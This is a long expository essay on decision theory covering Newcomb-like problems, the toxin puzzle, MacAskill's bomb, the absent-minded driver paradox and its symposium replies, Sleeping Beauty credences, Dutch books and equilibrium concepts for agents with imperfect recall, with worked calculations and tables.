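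A causal theorist can object that Ulysses is a poor model for the Newcomb chooser because he fears that his preferences will change. The chooser always prefers more money to less, and binds herself only to influence the prediction. Yudkowsky replies that the predictor treats her the same way whether she settles on one box a day beforehand or at the last moment. He thinks a rule that has her pay to decide early is inconsistent over time if the outcome is the same either way. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency as rational.

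Yudkowsky uses a case he calls Newcomb's Soda to show that EDT has the opposite problem. Researchers randomly give each subject one of two sodas, one of which creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavor, 90% drank the matching soda. At the counter, an evidential agent therefore values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. If she could bind herself before drinking, her choice would tell her nothing about the soda, so she would value chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000. She would therefore pay beforehand to prevent herself from choosing chocolate, even though she will prefer it at the counter.

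MacAskill proposes that causal theorists judge everything by its effects, including characters and dispositions as well as acts. They can then hold that the right sort of person to be may be someone who pays the driver, even though paying is the wrong act. He insists that this doesn't make the same thing both rational and irrational, since the disposition is rational and the resulting act is not. On this theory, though, a hitchhiker standing at the cash machine should still keep the money.

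Resolute choice goes further, but not as far as UDT. A resolute agent carries out a plan she has made, but Nesov's agent never made one, because she learned of the game after the toss. To pay, she must act on a plan she *would have* made. Christopher Meacham defended a rule of this kind in 2010, on which an agent should do what she would earlier have wanted to bind herself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares list him, Dai and the philosopher David Gauthier among those who had similar ideas before them.

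### The toxin puzzle

Resolute choice assumes that an agent can form an intention because having it benefits her, even when carrying it out doesn't. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that tests this assumption. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account by morning, and she can keep it without drinking the toxin.

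Kavka thought a rational person couldn't collect the reward. By the afternoon she will have every reason not to drink. She knows this at midnight, and she can't intend to do something she knows she won't do. Rewarding the intention doesn't help, because it gives her no reason to drink.

Gauthier disagreed. He thought the rational act is the one that belongs to the best life open to her, provided it is compatible with her sincere commitments. If the million is worth 100 to her and the illness is worth −10, a life in which she intends to drink and does is worth 90, while a life without the intention is worth 0. The life worth 100, in which she intends to drink and then doesn't, isn't available to someone who knows herself. So on his view she can form the intention, and she should drink.

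An updateless agent drinks too, assuming that only people who will drink can intend to. The hitchhiker case depends on a similar assumption, that only travelers who will pay can expect to pay. The driver detects lies, so she learns only whether the traveler expects to pay. A muddled traveler who sincerely expects to pay but decides against it in the city gets a free ride. The argument that causal agents die in the desert therefore requires that either they or the driver can foresee their refusal.

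### MacAskill's bomb

In all these cases the updateless agent accepts a known loss in order to do better in a history that didn't happen. MacAskill describes a case where the loss is a painful death. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if he predicted that she would take Right. He errs once in a trillion trillion times. He left a note in which he said that he had predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

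Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take Left, because if her algorithm output "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put nothing in the box. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. By the prior, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of D divided by a trillion trillion, while taking Right costs her $100. Left is the better policy unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion.

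MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. The updateless agent also violates it when she takes only one of the transparent boxes, pays the driver or hands over the $100, but the violation is harder to dismiss in the bomb case.

The case counts against UDT only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on finding the bomb. A commenter on MacAskill's essay asked what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor then almost always leaves the bomb out, and an agent who does find one can pay $100 and live.

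Even then, the commenter thought MacAskill had a point about people, though not about every possible agent. If the simulation is conscious and also sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation she will vanish whatever she chooses. UDT can't accommodate such selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and not to being a particular person within one. Humans plausibly do have selfish values like these.

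In his reply, Demski accepts the recommendation. He compares the agent to a gambler who took a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor, lost, and now complains that the bet was foolish. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should also specify how agents come to be in it, and should judge a policy by how it does across that whole process. An agent who would take Left can expect to go through the process unharmed and $100 better off than one who would take Right. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, only the end of the process counts, even though the problem also specifies the predictor's error rate, which describes what comes before. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also bases its defense on the dependence between the agent's choice and the forecast.

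The gambler has already lost her stake and can't recover it, whereas the agent facing the bomb can still save her life by paying $100. That difference matters to MacAskill's side. Demski would answer that allowing an agent to back out makes a policy worse, because a predictor can foresee it. That is true of the policy, but the critic asked about the act, and the two sides have no common ground for judging that.

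*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, a more recent post, suggests that we stop treating this as a dispute within decision theory. It discusses a variant of the bomb case and describes the reason for taking Left as something like cooperation with one's past self, which would be separate from the ordinary rules for choosing acts. According to the post, the recommendations stay exactly the same. That requires the duty to one's past self to outweigh everything else, including one's life, and most people who keep promises don't think promises bind them that strongly.

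## The absent-minded driver: planning and acting disagree

In the bomb case and the others like it, the agent learns something between the time a policy looks best and the time she has to act on it. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein found a case where the agent learns nothing unexpected, but his plan still looks wrong once he starts to carry it out.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his midnight drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He is absent-minded and knows it. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one, and he can't leave himself a note.

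A decision problem has imperfect recall if the agent at some point forgets something she knew or did earlier. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a soccer player who picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. She still knows that she is choosing for the second time. Absentmindedness is the special case in which the agent may face the same decision twice in one history and can't tell the occasions apart. It doesn't require a bad memory, since an organization that gives all its staff the same simple instructions for every stage of a job is also in the driver's position.

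The driver's problem resembles Newcomb's, although nobody predicts what he will do. He has the same reasons to consider at both exits, so his decision at one is evidence of his decision at the other. If he decides to leave, that suggests he is at the first exit, because he would have left there and never reached the second. But a decision at the second exit can't affect what he did at the first. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the same structure fits an agent with several copies, none of which knows what the others have done. Their example is an AI agent that people test in simulation before it acts in the real world.

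### The plan made at the bar

Suppose first that the driver can't randomize. If his policy is to leave, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If his policy is to continue, he reaches the motel and gets 1. Neither policy takes him home, so he should plan to continue.

He can do better by leaving the decision to chance at each exit. Let p be the probability that he continues. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth:

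4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, for an average payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him an average of 1.25.

The driver has to randomize afresh at each exit, because to get home he must do different things at two exits that look the same to him. A single coin toss at the bar would only choose between always exiting, worth 0, and always continuing, worth 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit a 1957 paper by Isbell with the general result that, unless a problem involves absentmindedness, some plan that doesn't randomize is always at least as good as any that does. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) is about algorithms for absentminded agents, so it has to include randomized plans.

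### The view from an exit

The driver is at the planning stage in the bar and at the action stage when he reaches an exit. Suppose again that he can't randomize, and that he has planned to continue. His plan takes him past both exits, so he gives a credence of 1/2 to being at each. Leaving is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. So he wants to leave, although his preferences haven't changed and he already knew he would reach an exit. But if he is a driver who leaves, he can't have passed an exit already, so he must be at the first one, where he should continue. His reasoning goes in a circle, like that of the traveler in Damascus.

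The conflict remains if he can randomize. If he made the trip 300 times with p at 2/3, he would come to the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so he should give a credence of 3/5 to being at the first. Call this credence α. Now suppose he considers a new value of p, to use here and at any later exit. At the first exit the new policy is worth 4p − 3p², and at the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Altogether it is worth:

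α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), provided α is at least 3/7. If α is 3/5, the best p is 1/3, which yields 9/5, compared with 8/5 for his original plan. He would stick to the plan only if he were certain he was at the first exit.

A driver who always reasons like this doesn't get the improvement. If he continues with probability 1/3 at every exit, he averages 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, less than the 4/3 he had planned on. The figure of 9/5 depends on a credence of 3/5, which is right only if he used the original plan at the first exit. He would have reasoned the same way there, so he is less likely to have got past it than he assumes. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest a diagnosis of this kind. Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility requires states to be independent of acts, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he does at the first. The student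 who saw no point in studying made a related mistake.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that a driver who can commit at the bar should commit to 2/3. They find the example paradoxical because two reasonable principles conflict. One is that an agent needn't revise an optimal plan unless her information or preferences change. The other is that she should always maximize expected payoff given her current beliefs.

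The change in the driver's beliefs need not be to blame, even though he was certain at the bar that he would reach an exit. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a note by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, shows that such changes can be harmless. A car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. Its passenger has no control over it and can't tell the exits apart. For $30 he can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the first exit, the chance of that is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, his credence that it is the first is 2/3, so the chance that the car passes both is 1/3 and the ticket gains about $3.33 on average.

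Both valuations are correct because he buys a ticket at every exit he reaches. He holds one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time and two winning tickets a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.5 × (−$30) + 0.25 × (−$60) + 0.25 × $140 = $5. At the start he would buy only one ticket, which loses money on average. So the driver can change his credences without being inconsistent, and the problem must come from what he thinks he is choosing.

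### Controlling only the present act

*Games and Economic Behavior* published replies alongside the paper. In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) wrote that the example seemed to have "touched a nerve". The replies differ mainly in how much they assume the driver controls when he decides at an exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, hold that he controls only what he does at the exit where he is. He should take his behavior at the other exit as given. Let q be the probability that he continues there. His credence in being at the first exit is then 1/(1 + q), and his choices are worth:

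- leaving: 4q / (1 + q)
- continuing: (4 − 2q) / (1 + q)

Continuing is therefore better by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), a result that Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* also derives. If q is 1/2, he wants to continue for certain, and if q is 0.9, he wants to leave for certain, so he can't consistently expect to follow either policy. Leaving and continuing are equally good only at q = 2/3, where each has an expected payoff of 8/5, so he has no objection to continuing with probability 2/3.

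Aumann and his coauthors call such a policy action-optimal. It is a fixed point because, if the driver assumes he follows it at the other exit, following it at this one is among his best choices. The ratifiable mixture in Death in Damascus meets much the same condition.

The answer matches the plan because both come from the same effects. At the bar, a small increase in p changes what the driver will do at both exits. The effect on the plan's value is the sum of the effects at each exit, weighted by the chance of reaching it, which is 4 − 6p. At an exit, he takes the same weighted sum but divides it by 1 + q to turn the weights into credences. The division doesn't change where the sum is zero. Piccione and Rubinstein prove in general that every optimal plan passes this test. Aumann and his coauthors conclude that planning and acting involve different considerations but no inconsistency, and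 *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar diagnosis by a somewhat different route.

The result can fail when an agent's information doesn't sort his decision points into separate groups, as Board shows with a counterexample in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*. A driver's information would have this structure if he would recognize the first exit on reaching it but, at the second, couldn't rule out being at the first.

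Even in ordinary cases, an action-optimal policy needn't be a good plan. Change the payoffs so that the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The best plan is always to continue. But a driver whose policy is always to leave will be certain that he is at the first exit. He expects that if he continued he would leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves and gets 1. Both policies are action-optimal, although always continuing yields 2 and always leaving yields only 1.

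Aumann and his coauthors reply that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. If so, he needs the plan he made at the bar to know which fixed point to use. Wei Dai, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver doesn't just remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and carry it out. An updateless driver does this without asking which exit he has reached. Dai guesses that Aumann and his coauthors wanted the probability of being at the first exit to play some role, as it intuitively should.

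### Other limits on control

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to how Piccione and Rubinstein set up the problem. He argues that a properly formulated decision problem never puts two points on the same path into one information set (a set of points the decision-maker cannot tell apart). The driver should instead be modeled as two agents with the same interests, each equally likely to face the first exit and neither able to control the other. If the other agent continues with probability q, the expected payoff from continuing exceeds that from leaving by 2 − 3q, which is zero when q = 2/3. So if both agents use the same policy, they must again continue with probability 2/3.

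Gilboa's game also has a solution in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues comes first and they get home, so their average payoff is 2, which no single driver could achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein object that Gilboa has changed the problem. They also doubt that anyone at an exit would think of himself as one of two independent selves.

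Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, lets the agent revise her plan only in part. She can change her present act and what she would do in situations her plan would never have led to. In any situation the plan does lead to, she will later assume that she has followed it, so changing her mind now won't affect what she does then.

Battigalli illustrates this with a player who sees a fair random draw of left or right. She can then stop and keep 2, or go on and guess the draw after forgetting it. A correct guess pays 5 after left and 6 after right, and a wrong one pays nothing. Her best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and guess "right", for an average of 4. When she sees left, she would prefer to go on and guess "left" for 5. But if she went on, she would later infer from having done so that the draw was right, and guess wrong. Every optimal plan passes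 Battigalli's test, and because the driver has only one kind of situation to plan for, he keeps to 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein answer with the example of an officer at the front who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them to fire. Similarly, an agent may forget why she reached a conclusion but remember the conclusion.

Joseph Halpern's 1997 reply includes a rule that an agent reconsiders her plan only the first time she reaches a given situation. A driver who is reconsidering is then sure he is at the first exit. With α = 1, the formula (7α − 3)/6α gives 2/3, so he keeps his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that wanting to change the plan might show a driver that he is at the first exit, because he would have changed it at the first opportunity. They don't see why a driver who is content with his plan should conclude the same.

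### Controlling the whole future

Lipman describes an approach that gives the driver more power, because he follows the policy he picks at an exit both there and at any later exit. His credence about where he is still comes from the policy he had when he arrived. The calculation that favored 1/3 over 2/3 made these assumptions, and a policy is stable under them only if the driver doesn't want to replace it.

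If his existing policy is to continue with probability p, then α = 1/(1 + p). Putting this into (7α − 3)/6α gives the best replacement:

new p = 2/3 − p/2

| Existing chance of continuing | Credence in being at the first exit | Best replacement | Value of existing policy at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 32/27 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
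| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

The replacement equals the existing policy only when 3p/2 = 2/3, which gives p = 4/9. The driver therefore leaves with probability 5/9 at each exit. Evaluated from the bar, this stable policy is worth about 1.19, roughly 0.15 less than the best plan.

*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein's response to the symposium, gives 5/9 once as the probability of leaving and once as the probability of continuing. The derivation supports leaving, since a driver who continued with probability 5/9 would want to change that probability to 7/18.

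### Is any one reading compulsory?

Piccione and Rubinstein aren't surprised that the paradox disappears once someone specifies what the driver controls. But the replies specify different things, and they see no reason why a reasonable driver must accept any one of them. Aumann and his coauthors had said that a driver could control a later exit only by some "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what mysterious process convinces him that changing his act now is a one-off that provides "no evidence about future behavior", when he will face identical circumstances later.

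A causal theorist can reply that the driver's present act may well be evidence about what he will do later, but that doesn't mean he controls it. The objection is also a problem for the approach Lipman describes. If changing his policy here is evidence about a later exit, it is equally evidence about an earlier one, so the driver shouldn't hold α fixed. If he lets α vary with the policy he is considering, he can arrive at another answer, a p of about 0.53, depending on how he forms beliefs about his location.

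Piccione and Rubinstein also reject the suggestion that the case without randomizing is uninteresting. A driver may have no coin and no way to imitate one, and rationality concerns choice among the options someone has. Without randomizing, no policy is action-optimal, because a driver who expects to continue prefers to leave, and one who expects to leave prefers to continue. So the solution offered by Aumann and his coauthors requires a driver who can randomize, while the plan made at the bar is well defined even for one who can't.

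Piccione and Rubinstein then restate the paradox with a computer program that calculates the rational policy whenever the driver reaches an exit. He can type Y to carry out the result, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. If the program calculates that he should continue with probability 2/3, and he assumes he typed Y at any earlier exit, then replacing it with 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5. This is paradoxical because someone with a program for rational choice should surely type Y whatever the alternative is.

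The driver would keep her program after every such offer only if it leaves with probability 5/9, and Piccione and Rubinstein say it is easy to find another test that this program fails. For example, a driver who received the offer at the bar would replace it with a program that continues with probability 2/3. They conclude that decision theory can't give a sharp answer here, and that theorists can at most clarify the logic of the different ways to analyze the problem. Lipman likewise denied that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees her situation.

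Later theorists have had to choose an interpretation before defining a solution. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2022) mainly use a definition in which players commit to their strategies before the game starts. They treat reconsideration during play separately, by analyzing a related game in which switching strategies causes fewer problems.

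## How the driver's beliefs combine with each decision rule

Most of the calculations so far assumed that a driver who continues with probability c should assign credence 1/(1 + c) to being at the first exit. That figure is controversial, and it is usually debated using a simpler case than the driver's.

Researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday, after making her forget the first awakening. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

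"Thirders" answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake up. Thirding weights each history by the number of indistinguishable occasions it contains, while halving keeps the history's chance and divides it among those occasions.

The driver's trip contains one such occasion if he leaves at the first exit and two if he doesn't:

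| | Leaves at the first exit | At the first exit, will continue | At the second exit | Credence in being at the first exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding (before rescaling) | 1 − c | c | c | 1/(1 + c) |
| Halving | 1 − c | c/2 | c/2 | 1 − c/2 |

When c is 2/3, thirding gives the driver a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first exit, and halving gives him a credence of 2/3. He tosses his coin after he arrives at an exit, whereas Beauty's coin has usually landed before she wakes. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, thinks this makes no difference. Beauty's coin could be tossed on Monday after she wakes, since the result doesn't affect anything until Tuesday.

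Halving has the awkward consequence that Beauty can be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads before anyone has tossed it. If she learns that it is Monday, she drops the quarter of her credence that was on Tuesday, which leaves heads with 1/2 out of 3/4, or 2/3. "Double-halfers" avoid this by keeping her credence at 1/2, but they have to give up the usual way of updating on evidence. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz argues that halving is the most plausible answer if rationality constrains how beliefs at one time relate to beliefs at another, and that otherwise thirding is.

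### Four combinations

An evidential driver is certain that he will use the same coin at both exits, so when he considers continuing with probability p, he supposes that he does so at both. If he is also a halfer, he gives each destination its ordinary chance, so he values p at 4p − 3p², as he did at the bar, and continues with probability 2/3. In an early draft, *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) took this as a reason to be a halfer.

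An evidential thirder gives double weight to the two destinations beyond the first exit. He values p at:

(2 × 4p(1 − p) + 2 × p²) / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

The expected payoff is highest, at about 1.67, when p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The formula appears in the appendix to *Remarks on the absentminded driver*. It corrects Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, which used the driver's old credence about where he was and gave 1/3.

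The evidential thirder arrives at 0.53 by maximizing the average payoff per exit reached, but the driver receives one payoff per trip. The two averages differ because the better trips reach two exits and are therefore counted twice. Over 900 trips with p at 2/3, for example, the driver ends up in the disastrous area 300 times, at home 200 times and at the motel 400 times, for a total payoff of 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. If someone recorded the trip's eventual payoff at every exit he reached, there would be 1,500 records, with an average of 8/5.

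A causal thirder starts from the same credences but avoids this mistake because he considers only what difference his present act makes. Aumann, Hart and Perry used this calculation, which makes exiting and continuing equally good if he expects to continue with probability 2/3. Schwarz's 2008 draft objects that every coin, whatever its bias, then has an expected payoff of 8/5, so it is unclear why he would be certain of choosing the 2/3 coin. The published paper points out that he needn't be certain. He can be undecided among several coins, provided that their average probability of continuing, weighted by his credence in choosing each, is 2/3.

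The causal halfer has the strangest problem. If he expects to continue with probability c, his credence in being at the second exit is c/2, and there a coin that continues with probability b is worth 4 − 3b. At the first exit, he gets an average of 4 − 3c if the coin tells him to continue. One would expect him to give that a credence of b. But a halfer who supposes he is at the first exit is in the same position as Beauty on learning that it is Monday, so he gives it only b/(2 − b), which for a fair coin is 1/3. The coin's value is therefore:

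U(b) = (1 − c/2) × b/(2 − b) × (4 − 3c) + (c/2) × (4 − 3b)

Leaving for certain (b = 0) is worth 2c, and continuing for certain (b = 1) is worth 4 − 4.5c + 1.5c². These are equal when 3c² − 13c + 8 = 0, so c = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74.

A driver who expects to use a coin with that bias still has reason to abandon it. Because b/(2 − b) curves upwards, the best choice is always to leave or continue outright. If he expects to use the 0.74 coin, tossing it is worth 1.32 to him, while either leaving or continuing outright is worth 1.49. Once he decides to continue outright, leaving looks better. Schwarz's *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* shows the same thing with home worth 1 and the other destinations worth 0. A driver who expects to toss a fair coin values the toss at 1/4 and continuing outright at 3/8. (The post gives 1/2, but its formula yields 3/8.) No coin is stable here,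 whereas a suitable mixture was stable in Death in Damascus.

The trouble comes from b/(2 − b). If the causal halfer instead used the coin's actual chance b at the first exit, in the spirit of double-halving, U(b) would be a straight line. Every coin would then tie at c = 0.74, and he could keep the 0.74 coin.

| | Chance of continuing | Expected payoff, judged at an exit | True average per trip |
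|---|---|---|---|
| EDT with halving | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| EDT with thirding | About 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| CDT with halving | Nothing stable; the balance is at about 0.74 | 1.49 for either act outright | 1.32 if he used 0.74 anyway |

### Why two of the combinations agree

The explanation for why two of the four reach the best plan came out of a debate about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone would accept one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At each awakening, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A halfer thinks both bets are fair and would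 want them at a tiny discount.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | None | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

However, an evidential halfer doesn't buy the second bet. She reasons that if the coin landed tails, she buys it on both days and loses 20. She thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so a gain of 10 on heads doesn't make up for that loss. Frank Arntzenius noticed this calculation in 2002, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust used it against Hitchcock's argument in 2008. A causal thirder also declines, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads.

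Rachael Briggs generalized the point in 2010. Let P(W) be the chance of a history W, N the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X what she gains from one bet if W is the actual history. An evidential halfer uses P(W) as her credence but counts the bet N times. A causal thirder counts the bet once but has a credence proportional to P(W) × N. Both accept the bet exactly when:

Σ P(W) × N × X > 0

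Briggs proved that someone who bets this way is immune to Dutch books, provided she has the same information every time she wakes. The calculation has to include the number of awakenings once. A causal halfer leaves it out, so Hitchcock's bookie can sell her a set of bets that guarantees her a loss.

An evidential thirder counts the second tails awakening twice, once in her credence of 2/3 in tails and again in the 20 she expects to win on tails, so reversing the bets can guarantee her a loss. Suppose Sunday's bet wins 30 on heads and loses 25 on tails, and the bet at each awakening loses 35 on heads and wins 10 on tails. When she wakes, she values betting at 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 35, or about 1.67, so she accepts, and she ends up 5 poorer however the coin lands. The same double counting led the driver to 0.53.

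### A defense of 0.53

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, nevertheless defend that answer. They argue that the driver learns something when he sees an exit. They divide the trip into two periods and combine these with the three destinations, which gives six possibilities. Seeing an exit rules out the possibility that it is the second period and he is already on his way to the disastrous area. If he initially considers the two periods equally likely whatever his destination, ordinary updating leaves weights of p² on the motel, p(1 − p) on home and (1 − p)/2 on the disastrous area. Rescaling these weights gives the evidential thirder's formula, although Milano and Perea say their argument doesn't depend on EDT.

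Milano and Perea support the updating with bets on whether the driver will end up somewhere safe, meaning at home or the motel. A bookie offers one bet before the trip and another at each exit the driver reaches. They prove that the driver is immune to a sure loss from such bets if and only if his odds of safety double when he sees an exit, which is what thirding requires. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 but is a halfer, so his credence in safety stays at 2/3. Before the trip, he accepts a bet that wins 11 if he ends up safe and loses 20 otherwise. At each exit, he accepts a bet that loses 6 if he ends up safe and wins 19 otherwise. If he gets past the first exit, he makes the exit bet twice, so he loses 1 whatever happens.

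The proof is a good argument for thirding, but it doesn't justify Milano and Perea's figure of 0.53. At an exit, their driver values only the bet in front of him, on the grounds that he has no immediate control over whether he bets at the other exit. But when he chooses p, he assumes that the same p applies at both. If he instead held p fixed at the other exit, he would be a causal thirder and the balance point would be 2/3. If he instead assumed that he bets the same way at both exits, he would be an evidential thirder, who can be exploited with the reversed bets. Milano and Perea argue that the driver reasons the same way at both stages, so if he chose differently at one, he plausibly would at the other too. That seems right, but it applies equally to accepting a bet.

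Their driver also does worse on the road, averaging 1.275 per trip rather than 1.333, a loss of about 58 over a thousand trips. Milano and Perea accept that someone who has to fix his policy at the bar should choose 2/3. They say that a driver who can choose on the road faces a different decision, with new evidence, and would regret having bound himself. But drivers who follow their rule can expect to earn less than drivers who follow the plan, and no predictor is rewarding the second group. This makes it hard to see how acting on the new evidence helps the driver.

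### Bets in colored rooms

The choice between Briggs's two good combinations may still matter, because Conitzer found a case where the fault lies with EDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which came later, relies on the evidential combination. It defends halving by pointing out that Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss only for halfers who follow CDT, and it argues that CDT is unsuitable for Beauty's problem anyway.

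In his case, Beauty wakes on both days and forgets Monday's awakening as before, but the rooms have colors. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's. There are four equally likely sequences: white then grey, white then black, black then white, and black then grey. If she wakes in a white room, she can rule out black then grey. Each of the other three sequences contains two awakenings, exactly one of them in a white room, so halfers and thirders should agree on a credence of 1/3 in each.

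Before the experiment, a bookie offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin comes up "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin comes up "opposite".

| | Second coin says "grey" | Second coin says "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Second bet, white or black room | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

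Everyone takes the first bet, which gains 1 on average. In a white room, a causal agent expects the second bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than the 24 it costs, and refuses. An evidential agent treats accepting in white as strong evidence that she accepts in black too, because the two rooms are symmetrical. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. She accepts in a black room for the same reason, and she loses 2 for certain.

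Her mistake, according to Conitzer, is a kind of selection bias. Accepting in a black room costs her money only in the sequence black then grey, which she has just ruled out by seeing white walls. So she counts what she would win in the black room and ignores what she would lose there. The recipient of the termite letter made much the same mistake by considering only the histories in which she receives the letter.

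Beauty could avoid this result by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black room. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right. The argument needs only one case in which the room's color has no influence on how Beauty decides, so it doesn't matter that we could also describe a case in which different parts of her brain make the decisions in white and black rooms. The argument still works if she is only 99% confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms.

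The bookie isn't exploiting inside information either. He could sleep and forget along with her, and she could know his whole strategy in advance. Conitzer also removes the memory loss by replacing Beauty with two women who reason alike and share a bank account, one woken in the white room and the other in the black room. He is less confident that a sure loss for two people shows irrationality. He also says that the argument doesn't seem to apply to cases such as the smoking lesion, where an act is evidence about the environment rather than about similar decisions.

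Halfers have a related problem, which Briggs counted against them. In a variant by Michael Titelbaum, Beauty sees a red sheet of paper on one day and a blue one on the other, and a separate coin decides the order. If she sees red, she can rule out only the possibility that the original coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. On the usual version of halving, her credence in heads then drops to 1/3, as it would if she saw blue, even though the color has nothing to do with how the original coin landed.

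### Equilibria for forgetful agents

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) turns the two good combinations into solution concepts for any one-player game with imperfect recall. Both concepts start from a strategy, the paper's term for a policy.

- In a *CDT equilibrium with thirding*, the player never wants to change her act on one occasion, assuming that she follows the strategy on every other occasion, including those she can't distinguish from this one.
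- In an *EDT equilibrium with double halving*, she never wants to change her probabilities for a whole situation, assuming that the change applies each time she is in it and that she follows the strategy in all other situations.

The best plan is always an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but neither converse always holds. In one example, the player chooses L, C or R in one situation and X or Y in another, and her average payoff is 5lrx + ry, where each small letter is the probability of the corresponding act. Her best plan is to mix L and R equally and choose X, which gives 5/4. Choosing R and Y gives only 1, but it is an EDT equilibrium because she can improve only by changing her strategy in both situations together. Choosing C and X gives 0, but it is still a CDT equilibrium because the payoff of 5 requires L on one occasion and R on another, and no single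 departure produces both.

The driver faces only one kind of situation, so his EDT equilibria are exactly the best plans. Consider the altered example where the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. An evidential halfer always continues, which is the best plan, but a causal thirder can get stuck with always leaving.

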